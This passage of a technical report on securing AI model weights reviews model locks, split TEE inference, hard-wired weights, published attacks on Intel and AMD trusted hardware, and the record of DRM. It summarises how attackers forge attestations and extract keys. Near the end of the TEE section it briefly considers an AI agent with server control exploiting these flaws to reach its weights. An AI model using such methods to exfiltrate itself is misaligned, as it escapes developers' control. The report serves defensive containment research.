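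They then hardened the lock by adding random noise to the training images and taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input. This gives a mathematical guarantee that no change smaller than R can alter the model's answer to an image. R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the amount of noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations. For example, with σ at 0.9 and p at 90%, R is about 1.15. But the guarantee cannot cover every trigger, because the genuine one has to alter the answer and so must be larger than R.

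| Hardened model | Unprotected accuracy | With trigger | Without trigger | After the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.28% | 60.88% | 31.95% | 28.10% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |

The attack no longer worked, but the model became much less accurate for authorised users. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images in 200 categories, the lock reduced their accuracy by two thirds. Yang and colleagues describe the link to a hardware fingerprint only as a concept and report no test with a physical PUF. Their experiments show that a model can be made to depend on a secret pattern, but do not show that a chip can keep that pattern secret.

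Two other designs have similar gaps. In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) hold selected units inside the network at secret values that act as passwords. They report an accuracy loss of about 1% and resistance to fine-tuning, but someone still has to store the passwords safely. In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose ageing parts of a chip with high voltage and then adapting the model to the chip's errors. Accuracy on chips without this treatment fell to about 10%. However, the researchers only simulated the ageing, and they assumed that thieves had no data for retraining, the attack that has most often weakened other locks.

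### Models split in two

A developer can also withhold part of the model. Most of the model runs on a fast processor that the user controls, while a small essential part stays in a TEE or on the developer's server. Someone who copies the exposed part has an incomplete model, so the protection depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing part.

Researchers first split models for speed. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report that running a whole network inside a TEE on an ordinary processor can make it about 50 times slower. They tested five ways of choosing what to hide, such as the first layers, the last layers or the 1% of weights with the largest values. The attacker had the exposed part and a similar public model, and could make fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples.

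The copies stolen from the split models were between 3.76 and 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. With no protection, the figure was 4.24. By this measure, the split models gave the thief 85% to 90% of the advantage of full exposure. The team also found no reliable rule for how much to hide, because the best choice varied with the model and the data.

Zhang and colleagues blame the usual practice of training a model before splitting it, because training spreads valuable information through all the weights. Their alternative, TEESlice, starts with a public model and adds small private pieces, the only parts trained on private data. Keeping just those pieces in the TEE protected them as effectively as hiding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier splits and no loss of accuracy. This suits a company that adapts a public model for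 its own use, but it would not help a frontier developer much, because most of what that developer wants to protect is in the large base model, which TEESlice assumes is already public.

For language models, designers have also tried to disguise the exposed weights. Suppose a weight is 3 and the TEE's secret number is 7. The TEE gives the GPU 21 instead of 3. For an input of 2, the GPU returns 42, and the TEE divides by 7 to get the correct result, 6. Practical schemes disguise whole tables of weights by rescaling and reordering them or adding masks. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the disguise must hide the weights from the GPU's owner while still letting the TEE remove its effect with little computation.

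So far, attackers have been more successful than defenders. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found a basic flaw in designs that save time by preparing a fixed set of secrets and reusing it. Many schemes already do this or would have to in order to run large models efficiently. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* then reported breaking ArrowCloak, a newer scheme. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) presented a systematic attack on a family of disguises, along with two additions meant to stop it. Earlier repairs have failed, so it would be unwise to rely on these additions until other researchers have tried to break them.

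GPUs with their own TEEs can hold a whole model, which reduces the need to split it. Splitting remains tempting on phones and on AI accelerators without confidential computing, where the alternative is to leave the whole model exposed.

If the missing part stays on a server, the developer doesn't have to trust the user's hardware and can cut off a copy at any time. But a language model would have to contact the server for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the model could produce at most 20 tokens per second for one user, however fast the local chip was. The server's answers could also help a thief rebuild the missing part, as the queries did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Keeping more of the model on the server makes rebuilding harder, but once the user holds nothing of value, the system is a hosted model.

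### Weights built permanently into silicon

The startup Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into a chip, which is the most extreme form of hardware binding. Nobody can copy such a chip over a network. If its designers also give software no way to read the weights, an AI system running on the chip could not send its weights elsewhere, even if it fully controlled the software.

The chip can still be stolen, and it would work for the thief unless it required a key or permission from the developer. A well-equipped laboratory might also recover the weights by examining the circuits, though this would take far more effort than copying a file.

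The larger problem is that the weights existed before the chip did. Training produced them as a file, and the chip's designers and manufacturer needed them in some form to make the circuits. A thief could steal any of those copies and run the model on ordinary GPUs. If the chip contains an open-weight model, anyone can download the same weights. To make the chip the only working copy, the developer would have to destroy every other copy, including backups, and then could not improve the model without training it again from an earlier stage. Each new version would also need new chips, a serious drawback for developers who update their models every few months.

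### How large the tested models were

Researchers have tested these locks mainly on models far smaller than those that containment is supposed to control:

| Experiment | Largest model tested | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues' attack | Digit-reading network | 0.8 million, each a single bit |
| Deep-Lock | Image classifier | 1.25 million |
| Clifford and colleagues, hard locks | ResNet-18 | 11 million |
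| Clifford and colleagues, accuracy of soft locks | BERT | 110 million |
| Clifford and colleagues, speed of soft locks | OPT-2.7B | 2.7 billion |

None of these experiments tested a lock on a frontier model. The 70-billion-weight model used as an example earlier is about 26 times the size of OPT-2.7B and more than 600 times the size of BERT. OPT-2.7B appeared only in a speed test, which doesn't show whether a lock can disable a model of its size. The split-model studies do include language models, but their main findings are about how the protection fails.

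Encryption with a strong key should work at any size, because a cipher scrambles a large file as thoroughly as a small one. There is less reason to expect locks that depend on training to work at any size. In Li and colleagues' tests, the larger networks were the ones that worked almost normally with the wrong key. Retraining may also be easier for a thief with a language model than these experiments suggest. Many of the tests limited the thief to a small share of a specialised set of images, whereas text is plentiful and other AI models can produce more of it. A language model that has lost some of its ability could also still write working code, whereas a classifier reduced to guessing among ten categories is useless. A convincing test at frontier scale would have to measure the locked model's abilities across many tasks before and after a well-funded team has tried to repair it.

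## Laboratory attacks on trusted hardware

Encryption works for a model of any size, but only while the chip that holds the key keeps it secret. Since September 2025, researchers have published a series of attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel's and AMD's server processors. The results challenge the containment argument's premises that nobody can extract the keys or trick the key broker.

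Some attacks expose the data on one machine, and others make one machine produce a false attestation. The most serious attacks extract an attestation key, which lets the attacker sign false attestations on any computer until the chipmaker revokes the key.

### Attacks that need physical access

A server keeps most of its working data on memory modules that plug in near the processor. Four recent attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and one of these modules. The attacks also require control of the server's ordinary software, which the owner of a machine always has.

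| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Memory | Works against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP (the current version of AMD's SEV) protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the newer type of memory, found in current servers. The prices for Battering RAM and WireTap come from The Hacker News (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

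Battering RAM let attackers read and change protected memory. WireTap extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. The WireTap team used the key to forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. They then joined a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain whose approved machines share a secret, and used a forged attestation to obtain that secret. A key broker that made only the same check would have sent them the decryption key for a model's weights.

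TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to current hardware. Using equipment built from second-hand parts, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine, which let them sign whatever they liked. One forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in a news report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's post. On AMD's newest chips, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine (VM). Those keys belonged to the program, so this result exposed one machine's secrets but not AMD's attestation key.

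*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed some of the practical obstacles. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which might have given the attacker away. The DDRop board is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After a single visit to install it, the attack runs entirely in software. The $159 cost does not include labour or research, but the team published its designs, so another attacker could skip much of the research.

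On Intel's TDX, the team started their own VM containing a backdoor and made its attestation show a trusted program's measurement. In the earlier example of the customer's engineer, the same attack could have made the altered program's attestation show the approved measurement, 7c1e, with a genuine signature from the chip.

The team also read the private memory of another VM on the same server. In another test, they switched a victim's VM into debugging mode, copied its memory in plaintext and put everything back, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. Each attempt at the switch had a 50% chance of working. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team showed these two results only under TDX's default setting. A stricter optional setting protects other customers' VMs, but the attacker can still falsify the measurement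 of their own VM.

### Why Intel and AMD exclude these attacks

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from these products' threat models, and SecurityWeek reports that they gave this answer to all three attacks of 2025. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gives the same reply to a group that included Battering RAM's lead author. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so the weakness will last as long as those processors stay in use.

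The exclusion goes back to a design compromise. SGX on personal computers encrypted at most 512 megabytes of memory, but the server versions had to handle up to a terabyte. To keep them acceptably fast, the designers gave up two protections. The server chips always encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeats. The chips also don't check that the data is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell if the latest entry is missing.

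Restoring the second protection would take a lot of memory and processing. Suppose the processor kept an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data. The counters alone would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 125 gigabytes for a terabyte, and the processor would have to check one at every read. It would also have to stop an attacker from resetting the counters.

Intel and AMD designed their trusted hardware for businesses that rent machines in a professional data centre and want protection from software intruders or curious administrators. The data centre's operator is supposed to keep strangers away from the memory modules, so after the WireTap attack Intel advised running servers in secure premises.

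Critics reply that many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. A commenter on Schneier's post defended the technology, arguing that its main benefits are protection from malicious software and proof of what is running, and that full physical protection would need the tamper-resistant casing of specialised security modules.

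The chipmakers' position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it leaves out the most important case for host dependency, in which someone has copied encrypted weights to a machine in their own building. This person has no guards to get past and no deadline. If the broker accepts any genuine chip that runs approved software, they can even obtain the key without forging anything. Only a protection that the chipmakers don't promise then keeps them from reading the plaintext weights.

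A vendor may fix a flaw even when it considers the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor inside the company's chips. AMD considered that attack outside the threat model too, but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

### Attacks from the host's software and firmware

TEEs are supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Attacks that need only control of the host's software or firmware therefore defeat a protection that chipmakers promised, and the chipmakers usually respond with patches.

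Mior, by a team at ETH Zurich, is one of the most complete laboratory attacks on trusted hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and needs a device such as a graphics card in the server. The team could then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine (VM), succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its signed attestations described the wrong software.

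If the true success rate were below 99.7%, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be less than 5%. But the team made every attempt on one chip, an EPYC 9135, so the results show that the attack is reliable on that chip, not how many other models it affects. The team thinks two earlier generations may be vulnerable but had no suitable machines to test.

AMD lists new security firmware to address the Mior attack, dated August 12, 2026. It planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December, after the attack became widely known in November. Customers then have to get an update from their server's manufacturer.

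Several related attacks appeared in the same year. Fabricked, from April, also gave a malicious host access to protected memory and let it forge attestations (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked does not address. *BreakFAST* reports a 100% success rate at forging attestations on two generations of AMD chips, using only control of the hypervisor. *Staleus* (2026) describes another way to read and write the memory of a VM that has passed attestation. So many flaws in one product line within a year suggest that researchers have not found them all.

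AMD's severity ratings can look surprisingly low next to such results. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* scores Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD gave a low rating to StackWarp, a January 2026 attack that researchers said could steal keys and passwords from confidential VMs. The scoring system lowers the rating of an attack that requires administrator privileges, which makes sense on an ordinary computer, where the administrator can already read everything. But in confidential computing, the administrator may be the person the design is meant to keep out. A developer who relies on TEEs to hold model weights should probably ignore these scores and look at what each attack exposes.

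Skyfall, an attack developed by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of the hypervisor and reads data without altering it. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack can recover parts of a protected VM's state from inside the processor. In one demonstration, the team obtained a disk-encryption key. This matters for host dependency because a program that decrypts weights has to handle the same kind of key. To make the demonstration easier, the researchers modified the test VM to pause while the key was exposed, though they say a real attacker could reach that moment by stepping through the VM's execution. AMD dated its microcode fix August 12 and planned the platform firmware for November.

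The deepest software attack affects AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, an older generation known as Milan. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which these processors derive their attestation keys. AMD had designed the keys so that someone who broke into old firmware could not sign attestations for newer versions, but an attacker with the root secret can sign for any version. The researchers reported the attack to AMD in April 2026, and the company replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

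The key broker can normally accept only patched firmware. This should work against an attack like Mior once the patch exists, because the attacker falsifies the VM's measurement but not the firmware version. Requiring patched firmware doesn't work if the attacker can sign for any version. The broker would then have to refuse all Milan chips, or accept only individual chips that it has other reasons to trust.

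*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) exposes less, but it targets AI services directly. It showed that a malicious host can reconstruct what users type into a language model by observing which parts of memory the tokenizer uses, without reading the encrypted data itself. The researchers tested three Intel processors from three successive generations, and all were vulnerable. They notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies in November 2025.

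The weights are probably safe from this method. Text leaks because the tokenizer looks up different memory locations for different words, whereas multiplying by the weights mostly uses the same locations whatever their values are. Encryption keys can leak the same way text does, and the researchers recovered one from an old encryption program that serves as a standard test. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replies that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent such leaks. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, calls the techniques already known and outside its threat model, and gives developers similar advice. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that uses memory in the same way for any input, and they consider the slowdown acceptable. The developer of a serving program has to add this kind of protection because the chip doesn't provide it.

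### Connections that end at the wrong machine

An attacker may be able to exploit the exchange between two computers even if both chips work perfectly. Attested TLS combines remote attestation with TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web connections, to assure a client that it is talking to a genuine TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a "diversion attack," in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one.

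Designers have tried to prevent this by cryptographically binding the attestation to the connection. Sardar's team analysed seven methods of doing so, and none stopped the attack. Affected systems included Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's design, which checks whether the software is intact but not where the server is. A standards group working on a replacement is now adding formal verification, which checks a protocol's logic mathematically.

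During a key release, a broker that checks an attestation and then sends the key over the connection could be vulnerable to the same attack. Weight Custody Manifest, the standard described earlier, encrypts the key so that only the attested program can open it, which should protect the key even if the connection leads to the wrong party. Sardar's team published its findings two months before that standard appeared, so they do not cover it. Given seven failures of apparently reasonable designs, a formal analysis of this one would be worthwhile.

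### Guards, locations and lists of approved chips

The usual reply to physical attacks is that strangers can't get near the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. To use an interposer there, an attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a working server and leave with the results, and several people would probably notice.

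This is a good reply for weights in such a building, although it means that the chip provides only part of the security and the building provides the rest. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways around the guards: an insider such as a technician or contractor, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and a government that compels access. Tampering in transit is a particular problem when an attack yields a reusable key, because someone who had the processor for 15 minutes on its way to the data centre could use its key long afterwards.

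The reply doesn't cover a copy running in the thief's own building unless the broker can tell that building from an approved site. A standard attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the chip's owner or location. The Ritual employee points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an Intel attestation that looks as if it came from Google's cloud.

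Brokers can therefore also ask for a signature from the company that runs the machine. Microsoft's Azure supplies one, and so does Amazon's Nitro system, although Nitro doesn't encrypt memory. Google's standard confidential VMs had none when the post appeared, but Google was reportedly working on one. Intel has designed a standard way for any operator to sign for the processors it controls, but the tools had not yet shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. In a project called Proof of Cloud, people inspect machines in person and vouch for their location, which is hard to do on a large scale.

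The strictest option is to accept only listed individual processors in places that the developer trusts. Chuang and colleagues mention this as a defence that some blockchain networks are adopting. It changes the leak calculation for many hosts. A broker that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor relies on every such processor in the world, including second-hand ones that an attacker can buy and work on undisturbed. A leak from a machine in the attacker's hands may be almost certain. With a list of 100 processors, the broker relies only on those 100, and an attestation key from any other chip is useless.

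The blockchain networks' responses to the 2025 attacks support this approach. According to the same post, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network lets machines in Azure join automatically because Microsoft signs for them, but other machines need individual approval. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Meta said that additional protections would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its WhatsApp servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the servers' AMD chips.

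A developer that runs its models in a few guarded data centres can keep such a list fairly easily, though an insider could add a machine to it. The list helps far less if the developer leases a model to customers who run it on their own premises, because the customers' processors have to be on the list and the customers can open the machines at any time. The Future of Life Institute's leasing demonstration and Weight Custody Manifest are both meant for this situation.

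### Which attacks could expose weights on a GPU

The attacks described here all targeted the central processor (CPU), its memory or the connection between the two. None of them read a GPU's protected memory, where most of a large model's weights are held during inference, or extracted one of NVIDIA's attestation keys. This is only partly reassuring, because the H100's confidential mode relies on a confidential VM running on an Intel or AMD processor.

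Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence by forging an Intel attestation, which let them present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. One of the applications they tested, a chat interface for a language model, passed the NVIDIA check while running without any TEE protection. The GPU that signed the attestation was genuine but had no connection to the program the user was relying on. A broker that received both attestations would have no reason to refuse the key unless it could also establish that the two chips were in the same machine.

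| What the attacker obtains | Attacks | What could happen to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A reusable attestation key | WireTap and TEE.fail on Intel, Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan | The broker sends the decryption key to an unprotected machine |
| A false attestation from one machine | DDRop on Intel; Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior on AMD | The broker sends the key to altered software on that machine |
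| Data from the CPU's TEE | Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop, Mior, Staleus, Skyfall | The attacker gets the key, or plaintext weights on their way to the GPU |
| Users' prompts | TDXRay | Probably nothing |

Attacks that expose data from the CPU matter less if the decryption key goes straight to the accelerator, as in one design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A false CPU attestation would also be less useful to an attacker if the broker relied on the accelerator's own attestation and encrypted the key for that chip. But NVIDIA's newer Blackwell, like the H100, still depends on the CPU's TEE.

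GPU memory may also be harder to reach physically because it sits inside the chip package. NVIDIA relies on this to protect the H100's unencrypted memory. Equipment for monitoring server memory turned out to be far cheaper than earlier work had suggested, and the same could happen with equipment for GPU memory. However, opening a chip package without destroying it is much harder than fitting a circuit board between a memory module and its slot.

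### From the laboratory to a real theft

A successful laboratory attack proves that a route exists and sets an upper limit on the cost of the equipment. It doesn't show how often a thief would succeed, because the researchers already had the access that a thief would find hardest to get. They owned the servers, controlled the firmware, could restart a machine as often as they liked, and had nobody watching the logs. In a guarded data centre, a thief would need an intrusion, a bribe or a forged work order to gain each of those advantages, and the $159 for equipment would be a negligible part of the total cost.

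A thief who runs a stolen copy on their own machine works in conditions close to those in a laboratory. The thief has as much control and privacy as the researchers, and possibly more money and time. The remaining differences are the thief's skill, a gap that published attack designs narrow, and anything the broker requires beyond a valid attestation. Laboratory results are therefore much better evidence about stolen copies than about theft from an approved site.

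No team reported extracting the weights of a large model. But a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it, and a 256-bit key is 32 bytes long even if the file is 140 gigabytes. The model's size hinders only an attacker who has no copy of the file and has to get plaintext weights past a data centre's monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

No theft by these methods is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that they wouldn't work. The largest developers have not said that they rely on TEEs to hold their weights, so thieves may have had easier ways in. A careful attack might also go unnoticed. The DDRop attack left the victim's VM running with its attestation unchanged. The record of published attacks is also incomplete, because governments and criminals have no obligation to disclose the flaws they find, and AI systems are now helping people look for flaws.

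An AI system acting alone could not fit an interposer, and it would have trouble with most of the software attacks. A copy on a rented server would normally control only its own virtual machine, but the attacks on AMD's chips require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS. An agent that administers a company's servers might already have that control. The software attacks are the relevant ones for such an agent, so it matters a great deal how quickly the company installs the patches and whether the broker refuses machines that lack them.

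## The record of digital rights management

Someone who runs a stolen model on their own machines is in much the same position as the owner of a DVD player or games console. The DVD player's owner has both the encrypted film and the key, which is hidden in a device they can open, alter and study for years. Companies have sold this kind of protection since the 1990s as digital rights management (DRM). Its record shows how long commercial protections lasted against people who wanted the protected content, which laboratory attacks can't show.

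### The darknet argument

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft explained why they expected such locks to keep failing. They assumed that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed film, song or program in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people to one another. They called the resulting network the darknet, whether people share files online or hand each other discs.

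Suppose a million people buy a film and only ten of them can break its lock. Without a network for sharing copies, there would be ten unlocked copies, but with a good network any one of those ten people can supply everybody else, so it hardly matters that the lock stopped 99.999% of buyers. The earlier probability calculation about one plaintext copy leads to the same conclusion.

Biddle and colleagues also distinguish between systems that are weak and strong against "break once, break everywhere". In a weak system, what an attacker learns from breaking one device opens every other device of that type. In a strong system, the attacker has to start again with each device, but can still leak whatever the broken device could open.

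The paper states two limits to its argument. Even a weak lock is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups. The paper also deals only with goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and excludes military, industrial and personal secrets.

Biddle and colleagues address host dependency directly, saying that a program can be bound to a machine only if the machine's identity is hard to fake and the code that checks this identity is hard to alter. They considered this easier than protecting a film, because a film also needs a hidden key. Even so, people had broken every software copy-protection system that companies had deployed by then. AI weights are more like the film than the program, because they are passive data that any suitable software can run. They contain no checking code, so their protection depends on keeping the key secret.

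### Discs, cables and streams

The dates below are for public breaks. Someone may have broken a lock earlier and kept quiet about it.

| Lock | What it protects | Launched | First public break | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | DVDs | 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years |
| HDCP | Video sent to a screen | 2000 | September 2010 | About 10 years |
| AACS | HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | 2006 | December 2006 | Less than a year |
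| Widevine, software level | Streamed video | 2010, when Google bought it | January 2019 | About 8 years |
| AACS2 | Ultra HD Blu-ray discs | 2016 | 2017 | About a year |
| PlayStation 3 | Console software | 2006 | 2010 | About 4 years |
| Xbox One, hardware level | Console software | 2013 | March 2026 | About 12 years |
| Denuvo | PC games | 2014 | 2014 | About a month |

The DVD's Content Scramble System (CSS) gave each licensed manufacturer a key, and each disc carried its own key, encrypted separately with every manufacturer's key. One software player protected its key badly, and in 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared that could decrypt discs without a licence. Others soon worked out many of the remaining keys, because the keys were only 40 bits long and the cipher had further weaknesses. Withdrawing the exposed key would therefore have achieved little.

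Film studios won a US case against a website that published DeCSS, but a Norwegian court acquitted one of the program's creators. Biddle and colleagues note that the code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. DVDs sold extremely well despite the spread of the code.

The designers of AACS, the system for high-definition discs, planned for stolen keys. Their revocation scheme lets new discs exclude a particular player without affecting the others. In a simplified version with eight players, each player holds four keys: one of its own, one that it shares with its neighbour, one for its group of four and one for all eight. Normally a disc's key is locked under the key for all eight. To exclude player 3, the manufacturer locks the disc's key three times, under the keys for players 5 to 8, for players 1 and 2,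 and for player 4 alone, none of which player 3 holds. With about a million players, excluding one takes 20 locked copies, which fit easily on a disc. AACS uses a more compact version of the same idea.

The first unlicensed decryption tool still appeared within months, using keys from a software player. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*, the licensing body quickly revoked those keys, but people kept extracting new ones from sources such as software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware. Revocation worked as designed, but it applied only to future discs, so the old keys still opened discs already in the shops. In 2007 the licensing body also sent legal demands to websites that had published one 32-character key, and users responded by reposting it widely.

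HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Its licensing body calculated every device's keys by adding up selected entries from one secret 40-by-40 table of numbers. Researchers warned in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices would give an attacker enough equations to solve for the whole table. In 2010 someone anonymously published the table, and Intel, which had designed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could now create valid keys for devices that had never existed, so revoking individual devices became pointless. A later version of HDCP replaced the scheme. An attestation system would fail in the same way if someone obtained the chipmaker's signing key rather than a single chip's.

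Widevine, Google's system for protecting streamed video, has three levels. L3 runs entirely in software, L2 decrypts the video in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and L1 also handles the decrypted video there. In 2019, a researcher announced that he had broken L3. Streaming services had commonly guarded against such a break by reserving their best picture quality for L1 devices. Pirated copies of shows in the highest quality still circulate, so someone is getting around the stronger protection too, though the groups responsible rarely explain how. A developer that leases models could follow the streaming services by giving customers with weaker hardware only its less capable models.

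### Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel SGX

AACS2, the copy protection on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, is the closest precedent for releasing model weights to approved hardware. After AACS failed, the licensing body kept the new specification secret and required stronger hardware. According to the Chaos Computer Club's talk, lawful playback on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD, Windows 10 and a seventh- to tenth-generation Intel processor with SGX. A server supplied the discs' keys only after remote attestation, and the keys were supposed to stay inside SGX's protected area.

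According to Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security engineering, Intel designed SGX mainly for this kind of use, where the computer's owner is the attacker. Cloud companies adopted it only later, in server versions that lack some of the original memory protection.

Decrypted Ultra HD films were circulating by 2017. In 2022, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues showed in *SoK: SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* that the trusted hardware could fail too. They ran PowerDVD on an unpatched Intel computer and used a published attack to extract its attestation keys, which let them sign their own attestations. CyberLink's server accepted their imitation of the program as genuine and sent it the AACS2 keys. The second and third premises of the containment argument, that nobody can extract the keys or trick the broker, had failed in a commercial product.

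A stricter server would have refused the unpatched machine. But the patches came as BIOS updates, which few people install to watch a film, and PowerDVD already worked only on certain processors. SGX.Fail examined six common SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months to release fixes after a flaw became public. Some products had the fix before then, others got it months later, and some never did. CyberLink had to choose between accepting vulnerable machines and turning away paying customers, and SGX.Fail expected it to keep accepting them.

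The same study examined Secret Network, the blockchain that later featured in the WireTap attack. Its machines share a secret that could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. On August 9, 2022, other researchers published an attack on SGX, including its source code. Intel had planned to give manufacturers until March 2023 before its attestation service treated unpatched machines as untrustworthy, but later moved the date up to November 29, 2022. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an inexpensive, widely available PC that was vulnerable to the attack, joined the network by following the ordinary instructions and extracted the secret.

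Secret Network stopped all new registrations on October 4, three days after the team confirmed the problem. By then the network had been exposed for eight weeks. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine during that time kept an encrypted copy of the secret and could extract it at any time without contacting the network again. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate excludes attackers who concealed their activity.

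A key broker for AI weights could face the same problem. If it waits for the chipmaker to declare a machine untrustworthy, it may keep releasing keys for months after an attack is public. An attacker could later extract the weights from any vulnerable machine that received a key during that time. The broker's operator would do better to set its own rules and stop releasing keys as soon as someone publishes a serious attack. That is easier for a developer with a few data centres than it was for CyberLink.

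By the time of the study, Intel had already ended the arrangement for new computers by removing SGX from its consumer chips in 2021. Intel states on a support page that, as a result, computers with 11th-generation Core processors or newer cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. The FPS Review reported that CyberLink's customers were told to keep their older chips. People who had paid for the discs, the drive and the software would lose the use of all three if they replaced their computers, while anyone with a pirated copy was unaffected.

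A protection scheme that fails by refusing everyone still contains the model, but the developer also needs to be sure that the model will run in a few years' time. The obvious safeguard is to keep a plaintext backup, but this weakens the protection.

### Two consoles

The PlayStation 3 accepted only software that Sony had signed with a private key. Each signature requires a new secret number, but Sony's software had used the same number repeatedly. A signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the secret number, so anyone with two signatures that shared a number could solve for the key. A group of hackers called fail0verflow announced this in December 2010. Devices that let the console run copied games had gone on sale four months earlier.

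The algorithm Sony used is sound when implemented correctly, so in this case an engineering mistake cancelled a mathematical guarantee. Sony sued several of the people involved and changed its keys in later software and hardware, but it couldn't change the code built into consoles it had already sold.

Microsoft's Xbox One resisted attack for much longer. It launched in 2013, and no one publicly broke its hardware-level protection until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a method at a conference. Every owner could attack the console at home, and Microsoft had described the design in public. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) notes that Tony Chen, a security engineer on the project, gave a long presentation about the design in 2019.

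A separate security processor in the Xbox One checks the signature on each stage of software before anything else runs. The first code it runs is only about 19 kilobytes, and Microsoft reviewed it heavily before building it permanently into the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists further precautions, including double signatures, disabled debugging connections and random delays that make physical attacks harder to time.

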